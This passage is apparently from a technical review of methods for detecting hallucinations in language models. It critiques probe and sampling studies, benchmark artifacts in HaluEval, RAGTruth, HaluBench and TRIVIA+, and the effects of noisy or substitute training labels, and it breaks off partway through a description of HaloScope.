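This argument applies only if the samples don't depend on the supplied answer. Aiersilan's didn't, because the model generated them from the question alone. The measured values are not exactly 0.5, perhaps because each copy of a question got its own samples or because the 400-item limit separated some pairs. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the measured value for a useless score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and 33 of the 36 sampling results lie within 0.06 of 0.5.

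Aiersilan calls this problem a "structural mismatch" and expects sampling-based detectors to do better when the model writes the answers. The paper still concludes that probing is more effective than sampling "in this regime". The results do not support that ranking, because only the probes were given the answers they were scored on. A fairer test would check whether the sampled answers contradict the supplied one, which would give the right and wrong answers different scores.

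### Near-perfect results on HaluEval

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reached similar figures with a more elaborate detector, which summarises the hidden states of up to 32 layers and passes the summaries through a neural network and then an ensemble of six classifiers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.984 for Mistral-7B and 0.986 for Llama 2 7B. The paper compares the detector with thirteen others, but none is a classifier trained only on the words of the supplied answer. According to Li and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval's question-answering data on instruction, and people annotated only a separate set of responses to general requests, but *MULTIHALUDET* describes the question-answering data as human-annotated and based on real model outputs.

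The source of an answer may be even easier to recognise in the second dataset. The right answers are TriviaQA's stored references, while the wrong ones are mistakes by Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The references are often just a word or a name, but a model may reply in a sentence. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 on this dataset too.

Alvi and colleagues also translated the data with another language model. On HaluEval, the AUROC was about 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.77 in Amharic. Translation partly controls for wording, because one model rewrites both answers and may remove some of ChatGPT's stylistic habits. It does not remove differences in length or level of detail, so the high score in French could come from detecting false answers or from detecting those differences. The lower score in Amharic could mean that the models represent facts less well in that language, or that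 they represent its words less well.

In their comparisons, Alvi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.76 for EigenScore on HaluEval with Mistral-7B, which conflicts with the 0.44 in Aiersilan's quantized study. A score based only on samples from the question should have an AUROC near 0.5 on paired answers, so Alvi and colleagues' version probably used the supplied answer in some way, or their data were not fully paired.

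### PARALLAX and its text baseline

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that clues of this kind explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. Their study covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets, but they ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the other 11 models with three probes and SelfCheckGPT, on two of the datasets.

They class HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of legal questions as supplied-answer benchmarks. Their control, TxtEmb, uses this formula:

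score = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts in which rare words have more weight, and cos measures how similar two such lists are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.98 for this baseline on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They give a detector a warning flag if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's on the same dataset, reasoning that it may be using only differences in wording.

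A control like this is a good idea, but the formula does not provide one. TxtEmb takes both answers as input, with the reference labelled, whereas a detector has to classify a single answer as hallucinated or not. As printed, the formula also gives the right and wrong answers to a question the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5 by the argument above.

Perhaps the program compared each answer with the reference instead. A right answer that is itself the reference would then match perfectly, and the AUROC would be close to 1.0 on every dataset built that way. That could explain the 0.98 on HaluEval, but the score would not be evidence of clues in the wording, because the baseline would have access to the right answers. This explanation would also be hard to reconcile with the 0.69 on TruthfulQA, if the right answers there are the references.

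A better baseline would train a classifier on the words of single answers, using the same training and test questions as the probe. Neither Aiersilan nor Alvi and colleagues include one, so their studies don't test the plausible suspicion that probes on HaluEval rely on wording.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also state that HaluEval puts the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. In the benchmark's standard test, however, Li and colleagues choose one of the two at random, and their question-answering prompt includes only one answer. In a separate experiment, they also gave ChatGPT the correct answer for comparison, and its accuracy fell to 49%. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing language model safety, also describes HaluEval prompts as containing either factual or hallucinated content. If the prompts in *PARALLAX* did contain both answers, the study departed from the benchmark's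 standard test.

### Inconsistent figures in PARALLAX

The 0.05 rule is imperfect because two detectors can have the same AUROC for different reasons, and a detector can beat the baseline by using the same clues more effectively. The paper also applies the rule unevenly. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, has an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, only 0.02 below the baseline. The paper leaves it unflagged in the main results and lists it there as the best result free of artifacts, but flags a variant of it with an AUROC of 0.95.

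Several figures differ from one part of the paper to another:

| Result for Llama-3.3-70B | Main results | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 and 0.40 |
| DRIFT on HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Text baseline on HaluBench | 0.77 | about 0.50 |

The paper also states that the baseline explains 81% of the variation in the detectors' AUROCs on supplied-answer benchmarks. This figure cannot come from the main results. The baseline has only one value per dataset, so it cannot explain differences among detectors on the same dataset, and on HaluEval alone their AUROCs range from 0.43 to 1.00.

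Other studies report much higher scores than *PARALLAX*, which raises further doubts. In *PARALLAX*, a version of SAPLMA that uses logistic regression scored 0.54 on HaluEval, close to chance. Aiersilan's similar linear probes scored at least 0.997, and Alvi and colleagues got 0.87 and 0.89 for SAPLMA. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the figures are 0.66 in *PARALLAX* and 0.91 in the quantized study. The models, prompts and layers differ somewhat, but the gaps are too large to attribute to sampling error. If HaluEval's labels were as easy to read from the text as Hussain and Kantarcioglu believe, a trained probe should predict them well.

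*PARALLAX* reports that a classifier trained on how much hidden states vary among ten sampled answers scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, well below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest this is because models repeat popular myths with confidence, but the score may come from how they split the data. They split it at random within each class, apparently without keeping the two answers to a question together. If so, for about 80% of the test answers, the training set would contain the other answer to the same question, with the opposite label. If the features come only from the question, a classifier that has memorized the training answer's label will mislabel the test answer.

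In their most useful experiment, they repeated the HaluEval test with answers that the model wrote itself, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. One would expect this drop if the probe had relied on the wording of the supplied answers. However, changing the answers also changes the label source, the mixture of right and wrong answers and the kinds of error, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

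### Whether HaluBench answers were freely generated

The main positive finding in *PARALLAX* comes from HaluBench, a benchmark that Ravi and colleagues published in 2024. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA each had an AUROC of about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Most other methods scored much lower. On RAGTruth, the study's other free-generation benchmark, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored close to chance.

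Hussain and Kantarcioglu regard the HaluBench result as genuine because, they say, models wrote the answers freely and an automatic judge labelled them afterwards. Some of their own results do not fit that description. The text baseline requires both a hallucinated answer and a reference answer for each question. In their main results, they report no value for this baseline on RAGTruth but 0.77 on HaluBench, which suggests that HaluBench contains such pairs.

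The transfer results are consistent with this. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench but 0.51 on RAGTruth. It even scored higher on HaluBench than on held-out HaluEval answers (0.64 in this experiment). The answers in HaluEval and HaluBench may therefore have been made in partly similar ways.

If some of HaluBench's wrong answers are altered versions of correct ones, the probes' score of 0.91 is open to the same doubt as the near-perfect scores on HaluEval, because alterations can leave traces in length or phrasing that are unrelated to what the reading model knows. The score also does not measure how well a probe detects its own model's errors, because all 12 models read the same 500 answers, which at best some other model had written freely.

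### Making true and false statements more realistic

Supplied answers have weaknesses besides their wording. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* criticises the statements that Azaria and Mitchell built from tables for SAPLMA's original results. Some of the false ones, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", are so absurd that a language model would hardly ever write them. Others concern facts that the model may never have learned. The number of possible errors also varies, because an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of many countries.

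These statements do, however, pass a test for clues in the wording. Azaria and Mitchell trained the same kind of classifier on the hidden states of BERT, an older and smaller language model that encodes fewer facts and so works as a control. On topics the classifier had not seen, its average accuracy was 54%, compared with 83% for one trained on the best layer of Llama 2 7B. Both models were given the same statements, so the wording seems to contain few clues that carry over from one topic to another.

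To make the false statements more plausible, the 2025 study used each model's own perplexity, which is low for text to which the model assigns high probability. The researchers inserted every alternative value from the table into each true statement and calculated the perplexity of each version. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model had learned it. They then drew a false version at random from those whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one, favouring the more likely ones.

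They built a second dataset from the models' own answers. Each model answered each TriviaQA question ten times, and GPT-4o mini labelled the answers by comparing them with the reference answer. They kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. The table shows SAPLMA's average accuracy at the best layer; guessing would give about 50%.

| Test statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7b |
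|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 83% | 71% |
| More plausible false statements | 74% | 65% |
| The model's own TriviaQA answers | 59% | 58% |

For the first two rows, SAPLMA was trained on the original statements. Training it on the more plausible ones raised Llama's result in the second row to 77%, so the probe still finds much of the signal when the false statements are less absurd. In the third row, the probe was trained and tested on the models' own answers, and the test questions came from a trivia website not used in training. A failure to transfer from tables to free text therefore does not fully explain the drop to 59%.

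Label errors are unlikely to explain the drop either. If GPT-4o mini had mislabelled 15% of the answers at random, a measured accuracy of 59% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 63%.

The third dataset removes the main shortcut of HaluEval, because the same model wrote the right and wrong answers. A probe also can't succeed by recognising difficult questions, since each question contributes right and wrong answers in similar numbers. For the same reason, semantic entropy would score close to 0.5 on it. But the dataset leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and a detector might do better on those, so 59% may underestimate how well SAPLMA would work in ordinary use. The probe also read only the last token of each answer, which Orgad and colleagues found less informative than the exact answer tokens.

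## Opposite results on one human-annotated benchmark, RAGTruth

RAGTruth avoids the main weakness of supplied-answer benchmarks, because language models wrote all of its answers and people labelled them afterwards. Two studies from 2026 tested whether probes can predict those labels. Probes did no better than guessing in one study but reached an AUROC of almost 0.9 in the other.

### How people labelled the answers

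RAGTruth covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and a language model writes its answer from them. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 2,965 inputs of three types. For question answering, the model received three retrieved passages, and for summarisation, it received a news story. For data-to-text writing, it had to write an overview of a restaurant or bar from details in JSON, a format for structured data. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 each answered every input, producing 17,790 answers in total.

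Two annotators independently marked every span of text that the source contradicted or did not support. They agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, and a third review followed when they differed considerably. In the final labels, 43% of answers are flagged. If each annotator also flagged 43%, their 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, close to the 0.81 for Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators.

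The criterion is faithfulness, so an unsupported claim counts as a hallucination even if it may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The annotators tagged these claims so that other researchers can treat them differently. They also tagged more debatable hallucinations, in which the data had no value for a feature such as outdoor seating and some models wrote that the restaurant did not have it.

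Probe studies usually reduce the marked spans to one label per answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a marked span of any type, and acknowledges that this ignores how serious the error is. An answer with a small unsupported inference about a bar's atmosphere therefore gets the same label as one with a wrong address.

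### Missed hallucinations

Niu and colleagues randomly chose 450 inputs for testing, 150 from each task. Of the answers in this test set, 34.9% are labeled "hallucinated", compared with 44.5% of the rest. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, and the mix of tasks is nearly the same in both parts. The annotators may have been less thorough or more lenient with the test answers.

Later re-annotations suggest that the original annotators missed many hallucinations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, cite RAGTruth++, in which two annotators reviewed 408 answers and raised the number of hallucinated spans from 86 to 865. Those answers originally averaged only 0.2 spans each, compared with 0.8 across the whole corpus, so the tenfold increase probably doesn't apply to the rest. Two of the *RT4CHART* researchers then relabelled 2,675 answers from the test set and found 1.68 times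 as many hallucinations as the original labels had recorded. The team used the new labels to evaluate its own detector, so an independent check would be valuable.

If "cases" means answers and the relabelling only added hallucinations, about 59% of the test answers are hallucinated, and more than a third of the original "correct" labels are wrong. In the earlier notation, *p* is 0.64 and *q* is 1.0. Under independent errors, even a perfect detector would score 0.82 against the original labels, so a probe that scores 0.88 must miss some of the same hallucinations as the annotators. This is plausible because people tend to overlook subtle errors, and a probe trained on their labels learns to treat such errors as correct.

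### The two results

Hussain and Kantarcioglu read the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B on 500 RAGTruth answers, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, including their own probe, DRIFT, at 0.47 and SAPLMA at 0.46. But their main results also list 0.78 for the classifier based on how much hidden states vary among ten samples, and 0.39 for PRISM, another supervised probe.

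In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on 15,090 answers and tested them on the other 2,700. They used an observer, a language model that generates no text and only reads the source, the question and a finished answer it did not write. They averaged the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at one middle layer, compressed the average to 512 numbers and fitted a logistic regression. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer to 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B.

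Rathmayr and colleagues also took a weighted average of the probe's score and the score from LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained to mark unsupported spans. LettuceDetect alone had an AUROC of 0.864, and the average reached 0.924. They chose the weights using the test answers, but this hardly matters because equal weights would have lowered the AUROC by only 0.0004.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the low scores to the corpus itself, but other results contradict this. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 13B model to detect hallucinations from the text. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 78.7% on the test set, where flagging every answer would give 52%. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.795 on Llama 2 7B's answers for probes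 trained on that model's own hidden states.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. With 100 test answers, a detector that performs at chance would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, but one with a true AUROC of 0.85 would almost never score 0.47. Annotation errors can't explain the gap either, because both studies used the original labels.

The choice of layer and token does matter. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging over the answer's tokens beat reading a single token by at least 0.07 with every observer and layer they tried. Reading the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.08. Reading only one token may therefore have hurt SAPLMA. However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested a version of DRIFT that averages over the answer's tokens and joins the results from several layers, and it still scored 0.47. The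 first of those layers is 60% of the way through the network, close to the 50% to 58% that worked best for the observers.

The amount of training data is a more plausible reason. The Grounding Probes had 38 times as many training answers as DRIFT. DRIFT feeds its classifier 49,164 numbers per answer, so the classifier can easily memorise its 400 training labels. Even with 15,090 answers, the observer probes overfitted when they used no compression and the default penalty on large weights. They fitted their training labels almost perfectly but scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on the test set. Either compression or a better-chosen penalty fixed this.

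Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that results on RAGTruth were still unstable with all 400 training answers. But on TruthfulQA, DRIFT was close to its best after 250, so a small training set does not always make a probe perform poorly. Rathmayr and colleagues' smallest experiment used 5,000 answers and gave cross-validated AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80. Training an observer probe on 400 answers would test this explanation with little compute, but neither study did so.

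It is also unclear from the papers which answers Llama-3.3-70B processed. It is not one of the six models whose answers people labelled. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave it the stored answers, it was an observer too, and the two studies do not differ in this respect. If it wrote new answers, as their description of a model "responding freely" could suggest, the human labels apply to different texts, and scores near 0.5 would be unsurprising. A missing source document is an unlikely cause, because they included the full prompt when extracting hidden states, and RAGTruth's prompts contain the sources.

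Rathmayr and colleagues trained some probes without documents, on up to 428,619 question-answering examples labelled by word overlap with a reference. These probes scored 0.64 to 0.72 against RAGTruth's human labels, well below the probes trained on 15,090 human labels. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the label source, because the layer, compression and numerical precision also changed.

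### Recognising the task and the generator

A probe could score high on RAGTruth by recognising the task or the generator (the model that wrote the answer), without comparing the answer with its source, because hallucination rates vary with both. In the test set, they range from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B, and from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks.

Given these rates, a shortcut rule that uses only the generator would have an AUROC of 0.72 on the test set, and one that uses only the task about 0.73. Niu and colleagues' counts for the whole corpus imply 0.84 for a rule that uses both. The table compares rules of this kind with the probe on Qwen2.5 14B. The figures for the rules are calculated from the whole corpus, while those for the probe were measured on the test set.

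| Answers compared | What the rule knows | Rule | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | generator and task | 0.84 | 0.894 |
| Data-to-text only | generator | 0.85 | 0.880 |
| Question answering only | generator | 0.73 | 0.858 |
| Summaries only | generator | 0.78 | 0.838 |
| One generator at a time, average | task | 0.74 | 0.857 |

On data-to-text answers, the probe is only slightly better than a rule that doesn't use the answer. The results for question answering are more convincing. Answer length could also contribute to the probe's accuracy there, since length alone has an AUROC of 0.71. But over the whole test set, comparing only answers of similar length lowers the probe's AUROC slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

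The last row shows results for one generator at a time, so the probe cannot score higher by recognising which model wrote an answer. Its AUROC ranges from 0.811 for GPT-4, which has only 42 hallucinated test answers, to 0.916 for Llama 2 13B. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that pooling the generators and tasks makes detection look easier.

They also retrained the probe without one generator's answers and tested it on that generator. The AUROC changed little, and they put the likely drop at no more than about 0.02. This is good evidence that the probe works on an unfamiliar generator, at least one from the same period. It doesn't show how much of the pooled score comes from telling generators apart, because each of these tests involves only one generator.

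Task is the harder shortcut to exclude. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a linear probe on Llama 2 7B's hidden states could detect without error whether the prompt contained JSON. On that model's answers, flagging every data-to-text answer as hallucinated gave an AUROC of 0.71. *ReDeEP* (2024), a detector that tracks how much a model draws on the source versus its memory, scored 0.73 on the same answers. Within single tasks, it scored 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text.

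The study by Dubanowska and colleagues is also the only one of these to report probe results with both generator and task held fixed. Its logistic-regression probes scored 0.69 for question answering, 0.66 for data-to-text and 0.64 for summaries. With one layer for all three tasks, they scored 0.56 to 0.60. These figures may be too low. The probes read only the last token, and for two tasks the AUROC equals the reported recall to four decimal places. This happens when AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores and recall is averaged over both classes. It is unknown how well the observer probes would do under the same restriction.

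Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample may also have offered fewer shortcuts. They describe it as news and question answering, and its split of 153 to 347 fits the 29% hallucination rate of those two tasks, so it probably contained no data-to-text answers. But if it contained stored answers from all six generators, a probe that only identified the generator could have scored about 0.75. In that case, a score of 0.47 means that the probes failed to learn even this shortcut, which suggests overfitting or mismatched labels rather than a general limit on probes.

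### What an observer probe can show

An observer probe has no access to the computation that produced the answer. When Qwen2.5 3B reads an answer by GPT-4, it can use only the text and what it learned in training. A high AUROC within one generator and one task would show that the source and the answer together contain signs of unsupported content, and that the observer's hidden states encode them. Observer probes are useful because they can be applied to text from models whose hidden states are private.

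Such a result would not show that GPT-4 had any internal sign of its own error. The claim in Azaria and Mitchell's title, that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying", is about the model that produces the statement. An observer model can detect that an opening time differs from the source even if nothing in the generator's hidden states marked the time as doubtful. The generator might also represent uncertainty about a claim that looks normal to the observer.

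A probe that reads the generator's own hidden states may still be using evidence available to any reader, because the generator also processes its answer as it writes. A better test would compare the generator's hidden states with those of an equally capable observer model, on the same answers and with the same training labels. If the generator's states predicted errors better, they would probably contain information that the text does not. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run this comparison.

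Rathmayr and colleagues also compared the probes with the observers' explicit verdicts. When asked whether any part of an answer was unsupported, the four observers had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states carry information that the verdicts lack. But the probes had learned from 15,090 labels, which reflect differences between tasks and generators as well as RAGTruth's rule on missing values. The observers got a single untested prompt and no examples, so some of the gap may come from the probes' training on the benchmark.

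## Probes trained on noisy, automatic or substitute labels

Wrong labels can make a trained probe worse at detecting hallucinations, make its measured accuracy differ from its true accuracy, and teach it to repeat the label source's mistakes. Researchers need accurate test labels to tell these effects apart, even if they train on poor ones, and few studies have both sets of labels.

### Controlled noise in TRIVIA+

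*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied documents. Like RAGTruth, it tests faithfulness. Up to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counts as hallucinated if the final label for any of its sentences is "contradicted by the documents" or "not mentioned in them". By this standard, 35% of the answers are hallucinated.

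These labels, which Chen and colleagues call clean, probably still contain some errors, although combining several annotators' votes helps. The task was hard. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.46.

The benchmark also comes with four noisy versions of the labels:

| Label set | How it was made | Wrong labels |
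|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | A commercial language model labels every answer | 25% |
| Dissenting annotator | One randomly chosen annotator's labels replace the final ones wherever they differ, with more annotators added if needed | 15% |
| Dissenting labels | At randomly chosen places, a label from someone who disagreed replaces the final one | 15% |
| Random flips | Randomly chosen labels are reversed | 15% |

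None of the three trained detectors in the study is a hidden-state probe. Two are prompts for a language model. One adds three labelled examples to the weak judge's prompt, and the other is a version of that prompt rewritten by an automatic tool. The third detector is Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to label answers from their text. Chen and colleagues also ran ReDeEP, which reads internal states but does not learn from labels.

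Noisy training labels changed the F1 scores of the two prompts, which use only three examples, by at most 0.014. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which was always tested on clean labels.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Weak judge | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Dissenting annotator | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting labels | 0.632 | 0.684 |
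| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

All four noisy sets lowered F1 by only 0.02 to 0.03, and accuracy rose slightly with random flips. These differences are too small to show which kind of noise does the most harm, because each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 0.02 with 645 test answers, and Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the test set itself. They claim in the introduction that noise related to the content of an answer significantly hinders detection, unlike random noise, but they report no significant difference between the two in the results section.

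Noise in the test labels had a much larger effect. Here the trained detectors learned from clean labels, and only the test labels changed. The table gives accuracy and includes SelfCheckGPT, which is not trained.

| Detector | Clean | Weak judge | Dissenting annotator | Dissenting labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 0.738 | 0.930 | 0.716 | 0.684 | 0.656 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 | 0.699 | 0.670 | 0.648 |
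| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.665 | 0.605 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.578 |

For the two prompts, random flips lowered accuracy about as much as one would expect from independent errors. If 15% of labels are flipped, an accuracy of 0.738 should fall to 0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15, or 0.67, and the measured value is 0.656. The accuracy of the other two detectors fell further, probably because Chen and colleagues reset those detectors' cut-offs to maximise F1 on the noisy labels.

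The dissenting annotator's labels contain just as many errors but lower the prompts' scores by only about 0.02. Chen and colleagues suggest that these errors occur on difficult answers, where the detectors also err. When a detector and a label are wrong about the same answer, the detector is scored as correct.

This effect is extreme with the weak judge. Based on their precision and recall on clean labels, all four detectors would have had an accuracy of about 0.62 or 0.63 if their errors had been independent of the judge's. The two prompts scored over 0.91 because they apparently use the judge's language model and much the same instructions, so they repeat most of its mistakes. They did not learn those mistakes from their examples, which had clean labels. Even Mistral-7B, a different model, scored 0.685, somewhat higher than expected if the errors were independent.

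Chen and colleagues do not report results for detectors trained and tested on the same noisy labels, which is the usual arrangement in probe studies. Such a test could show that Mistral-7B had learned some of the weak judge's mistakes, if training on that judge's labels raised its agreement with the judge but lowered its accuracy on clean labels. The labels are public, so other researchers could try this with hidden-state probes. Probes may respond differently to noise, because fine-tuning Mistral-7B adjusts millions of parameters, while training a logistic-regression probe adjusts only a few thousand.

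### Training on a small judge's verdicts

The weak-supervision study by Salehmohamed and colleagues uses the setup that the TRIVIA+ experiments lack. Llama 2 7B answered questions from SQuAD v2, where some passages do not contain the answer and the model should say so. The abstract describes combining three signals (substring matching, embedding similarity and a judge), but the probes are trained only on the judge's labels.

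Each answer gets two labels. The first, the hybrid label, comes from a sequence of rules. An answer that contains a reference answer counts as correct. Otherwise, a small model turns the answer and the references into vectors, and the answer counts as correct if the highest cosine similarity is at least 0.72. For questions the passage doesn't answer, the rules check for phrases such as "not enough information" and mark any specific factual claim as hallucinated.

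The second label is the verdict of the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on whether the passage fully supports the answer. Salehmohamed and colleagues store both labels and suggest averaging them in future work, but they train all five of their probes on the judge's verdict.

The probes range from a small neural network that reads the average of all the hidden states to transformers that can compare layers and tokens. The table shows their AUROCs on the training data and on the 5,000 held-out answers.

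| Probe | Training data | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all layers and tokens | 0.953 | 0.744 |
| Each layer separately | 0.866 | 0.807 |
| Transformer over all layers and tokens | 0.926 | 0.849 |
| Transformer within layers, then across them | 0.895 | 0.858 |
| Attention across layers at each token | 0.919 | 0.829 |

The simplest probe fits its training labels best but does worst on new answers, so much of what it learned must have been specific to individual training answers, probably including some of the judge's random mistakes. To discourage this, the study uses label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 0.975 and a label of 0 with 0.025 so that training does not reward complete certainty. Smoothing evidently did not prevent overfitting.

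The paper does not state which label it used to score the held-out answers, but the context implies that it was again Mistral's verdict. No person checked a sample. The AUROC of 0.858 therefore measures how well a probe predicts the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model, and it is unknown how well the probe detects hallucinations. In the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, small judges agreed with people much less than the leading ones did, although those judges had no passage to consult.

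A human-labelled sample of a few hundred answers would give an estimate of (*p* + *q*)/2, the ceiling if the probe's errors are independent of the judge's. If that estimate were clearly below 0.858, the best probe would almost certainly share some of the judge's mistakes.

Answer length would probably help to predict a faithfulness judge's verdicts, because a longer answer gives the judge more claims to reject. Salehmohamed and colleagues store 96 token positions for every answer and fill the unused ones with zeros. If the simplest probe averages over those zeros too, as its formula suggests, short answers produce smaller averages, and the probe can infer length from the size of the average. The transformers could also detect where the zeros begin.

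The study also scored four simple measures of an answer's similarity to the references. Their AUROCs were 0.41 to 0.42, below chance, possibly only because high similarity was counted as a sign of hallucination. Reversing the scores would give 0.58 to 0.59. Because these values are still low and the hybrid label depends partly on similarity, that label may often disagree with the judge. Scoring the same probes against the stored hybrid labels would be an easy way to test whether their accuracy depends on Mistral's tendencies as a judge.

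### Learning from a model's stated confidence

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, replaced correctness labels with a language model's own estimate of whether a statement is true. Unlike Salehmohamed and colleagues, they tested their probe against labels from other sources, so their results show how much accuracy the probe loses when trained on the substitute.

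IRIS prompts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about a statement and then write "TRUE" or "FALSE". The probe takes as input the hidden state of the last token of this response. The model also writes a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is correct, and IRIS uses this number as the training label. The label is called "soft" because it can take any value in that range, and a "pseudo-label" because nobody has checked it. Here 1 means correct, the opposite of the convention in the earlier formulas.

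Two changes to the training make the probe less sensitive to wrong labels. First, the target *t* is a mixture of the stated probability *s* and the probe's current estimate *p*:

t = βs + (1 − β)p

With β = 0.8, a stated probability of 0.9 and a current estimate of 0.2 give a target of 0.76. The probe's own estimate thus moderates a label that it finds implausible. Second, the loss has an extra term with the two roles reversed:

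−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)] − φ[p log t + (1 − p) log(1 − t)]

The first bracket is the ordinary loss for logistic regression, and φ sets the weight of the second, the reversed term. If the target stays at 0.76 while the probe's estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.001, the ordinary term rises from 1.28 to 5.25, but the reversed term (with φ = 1) rises only from 1.20 to 1.43. The ordinary term gives great weight to labels far from the probe's estimate, and such labels are often wrong. The reversed term adds only a moderate penalty for them.

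Srey and colleagues tested IRIS on three collections. True-False contains the statements from the original SAPLMA study, HaluEval2 contains human-labelled ChatGPT responses, and HELM contains continuations of Wikipedia articles by six models. The last column gives the result for the same type of classifier trained on the same hidden states, but with the datasets' own labels.

| Dataset | Model's direct verdict | Trained on stated confidence | Trained on dataset labels |
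|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | 87.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| HaluEval2 | 60.8% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| HELM | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

The substitute labels lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on True-False, 6 on HaluEval2 and 9 on HELM. The drop was smallest on simple facts, where the model's verdicts are mostly right.

The probe can also be more accurate than its label source. With the smallest model tested (0.5 billion parameters), IRIS was 12 points more accurate than a rule that accepts every statement with a stated probability above 0.5. A probe that only copied the stated probabilities could not outperform this rule. If many of the errors in the stated probabilities have no consistent relation to the hidden state, they partly cancel out in training, as the theory of random label noise predicts.

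However, the probe's input contains more information than the stated probability. The hidden state comes after the model has reasoned and written its verdict, so a probe that only recovered the word "TRUE" or "FALSE" would already match the first column of the table. The improvement over that column better measures what the hidden state adds.

A probe that gives every statement the same label can also score high accuracy. IRIS, SAPLMA and the probe trained on dataset labels all scored exactly 93.22% on the open-domain part of HaluEval2. This would happen if about 93% of the test statements had the same label and all three probes always predicted it. AUROC would have shown whether the probes ranked true statements above false ones.

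The method fails when the stated probabilities are all wrong in the same direction. When Srey and colleagues added "I think the answer is false" to the prompts only in the reasoning step, accuracy on True-False fell by less than 2 points, because the hidden states still reflected the correct reasoning. When they used such misleading prompts to ask for a probability, every answer was close to zero. Something similar happened on mathematics problems with a badly worded prompt. No choice of loss can help in these cases, because the labels no longer distinguish true statements from false ones.

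Srey and colleagues also trained the probe on labels from SAR, an uncertainty score based on ten sampled answers. The probe again did better than its label source, reaching 74% on True-False, 74% on HaluEval2 and 66% on HELM, compared with 60%, 66% and 59% for SAR alone. However, SAR's cut-off was the median score, which is a poor choice when true and false statements are not equally common. SAR was the better label source for HaluEval2 and stated confidence was better for the other two, so neither is a reliable choice for every dataset.

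### HaloScope and labels from unlabelled answers

An earlier method, *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), estimates labels from how the hidden states of many unlabelled answers are spread out, without a judge or a stated probability. It assumes that most answers are truthful and that the hidden states of hallucinated ones lie further from the average.

They take the last token's hidden state for each answer, subtract the average over all answers, and find the few directions in which the results vary most. In mathematical terms, these are the top singular vectors v₁, ..., vₖ, with singular values σ₁, ..., σₖ that measure how much variation each direction contains. An answer with centred hidden state *f* gets the score

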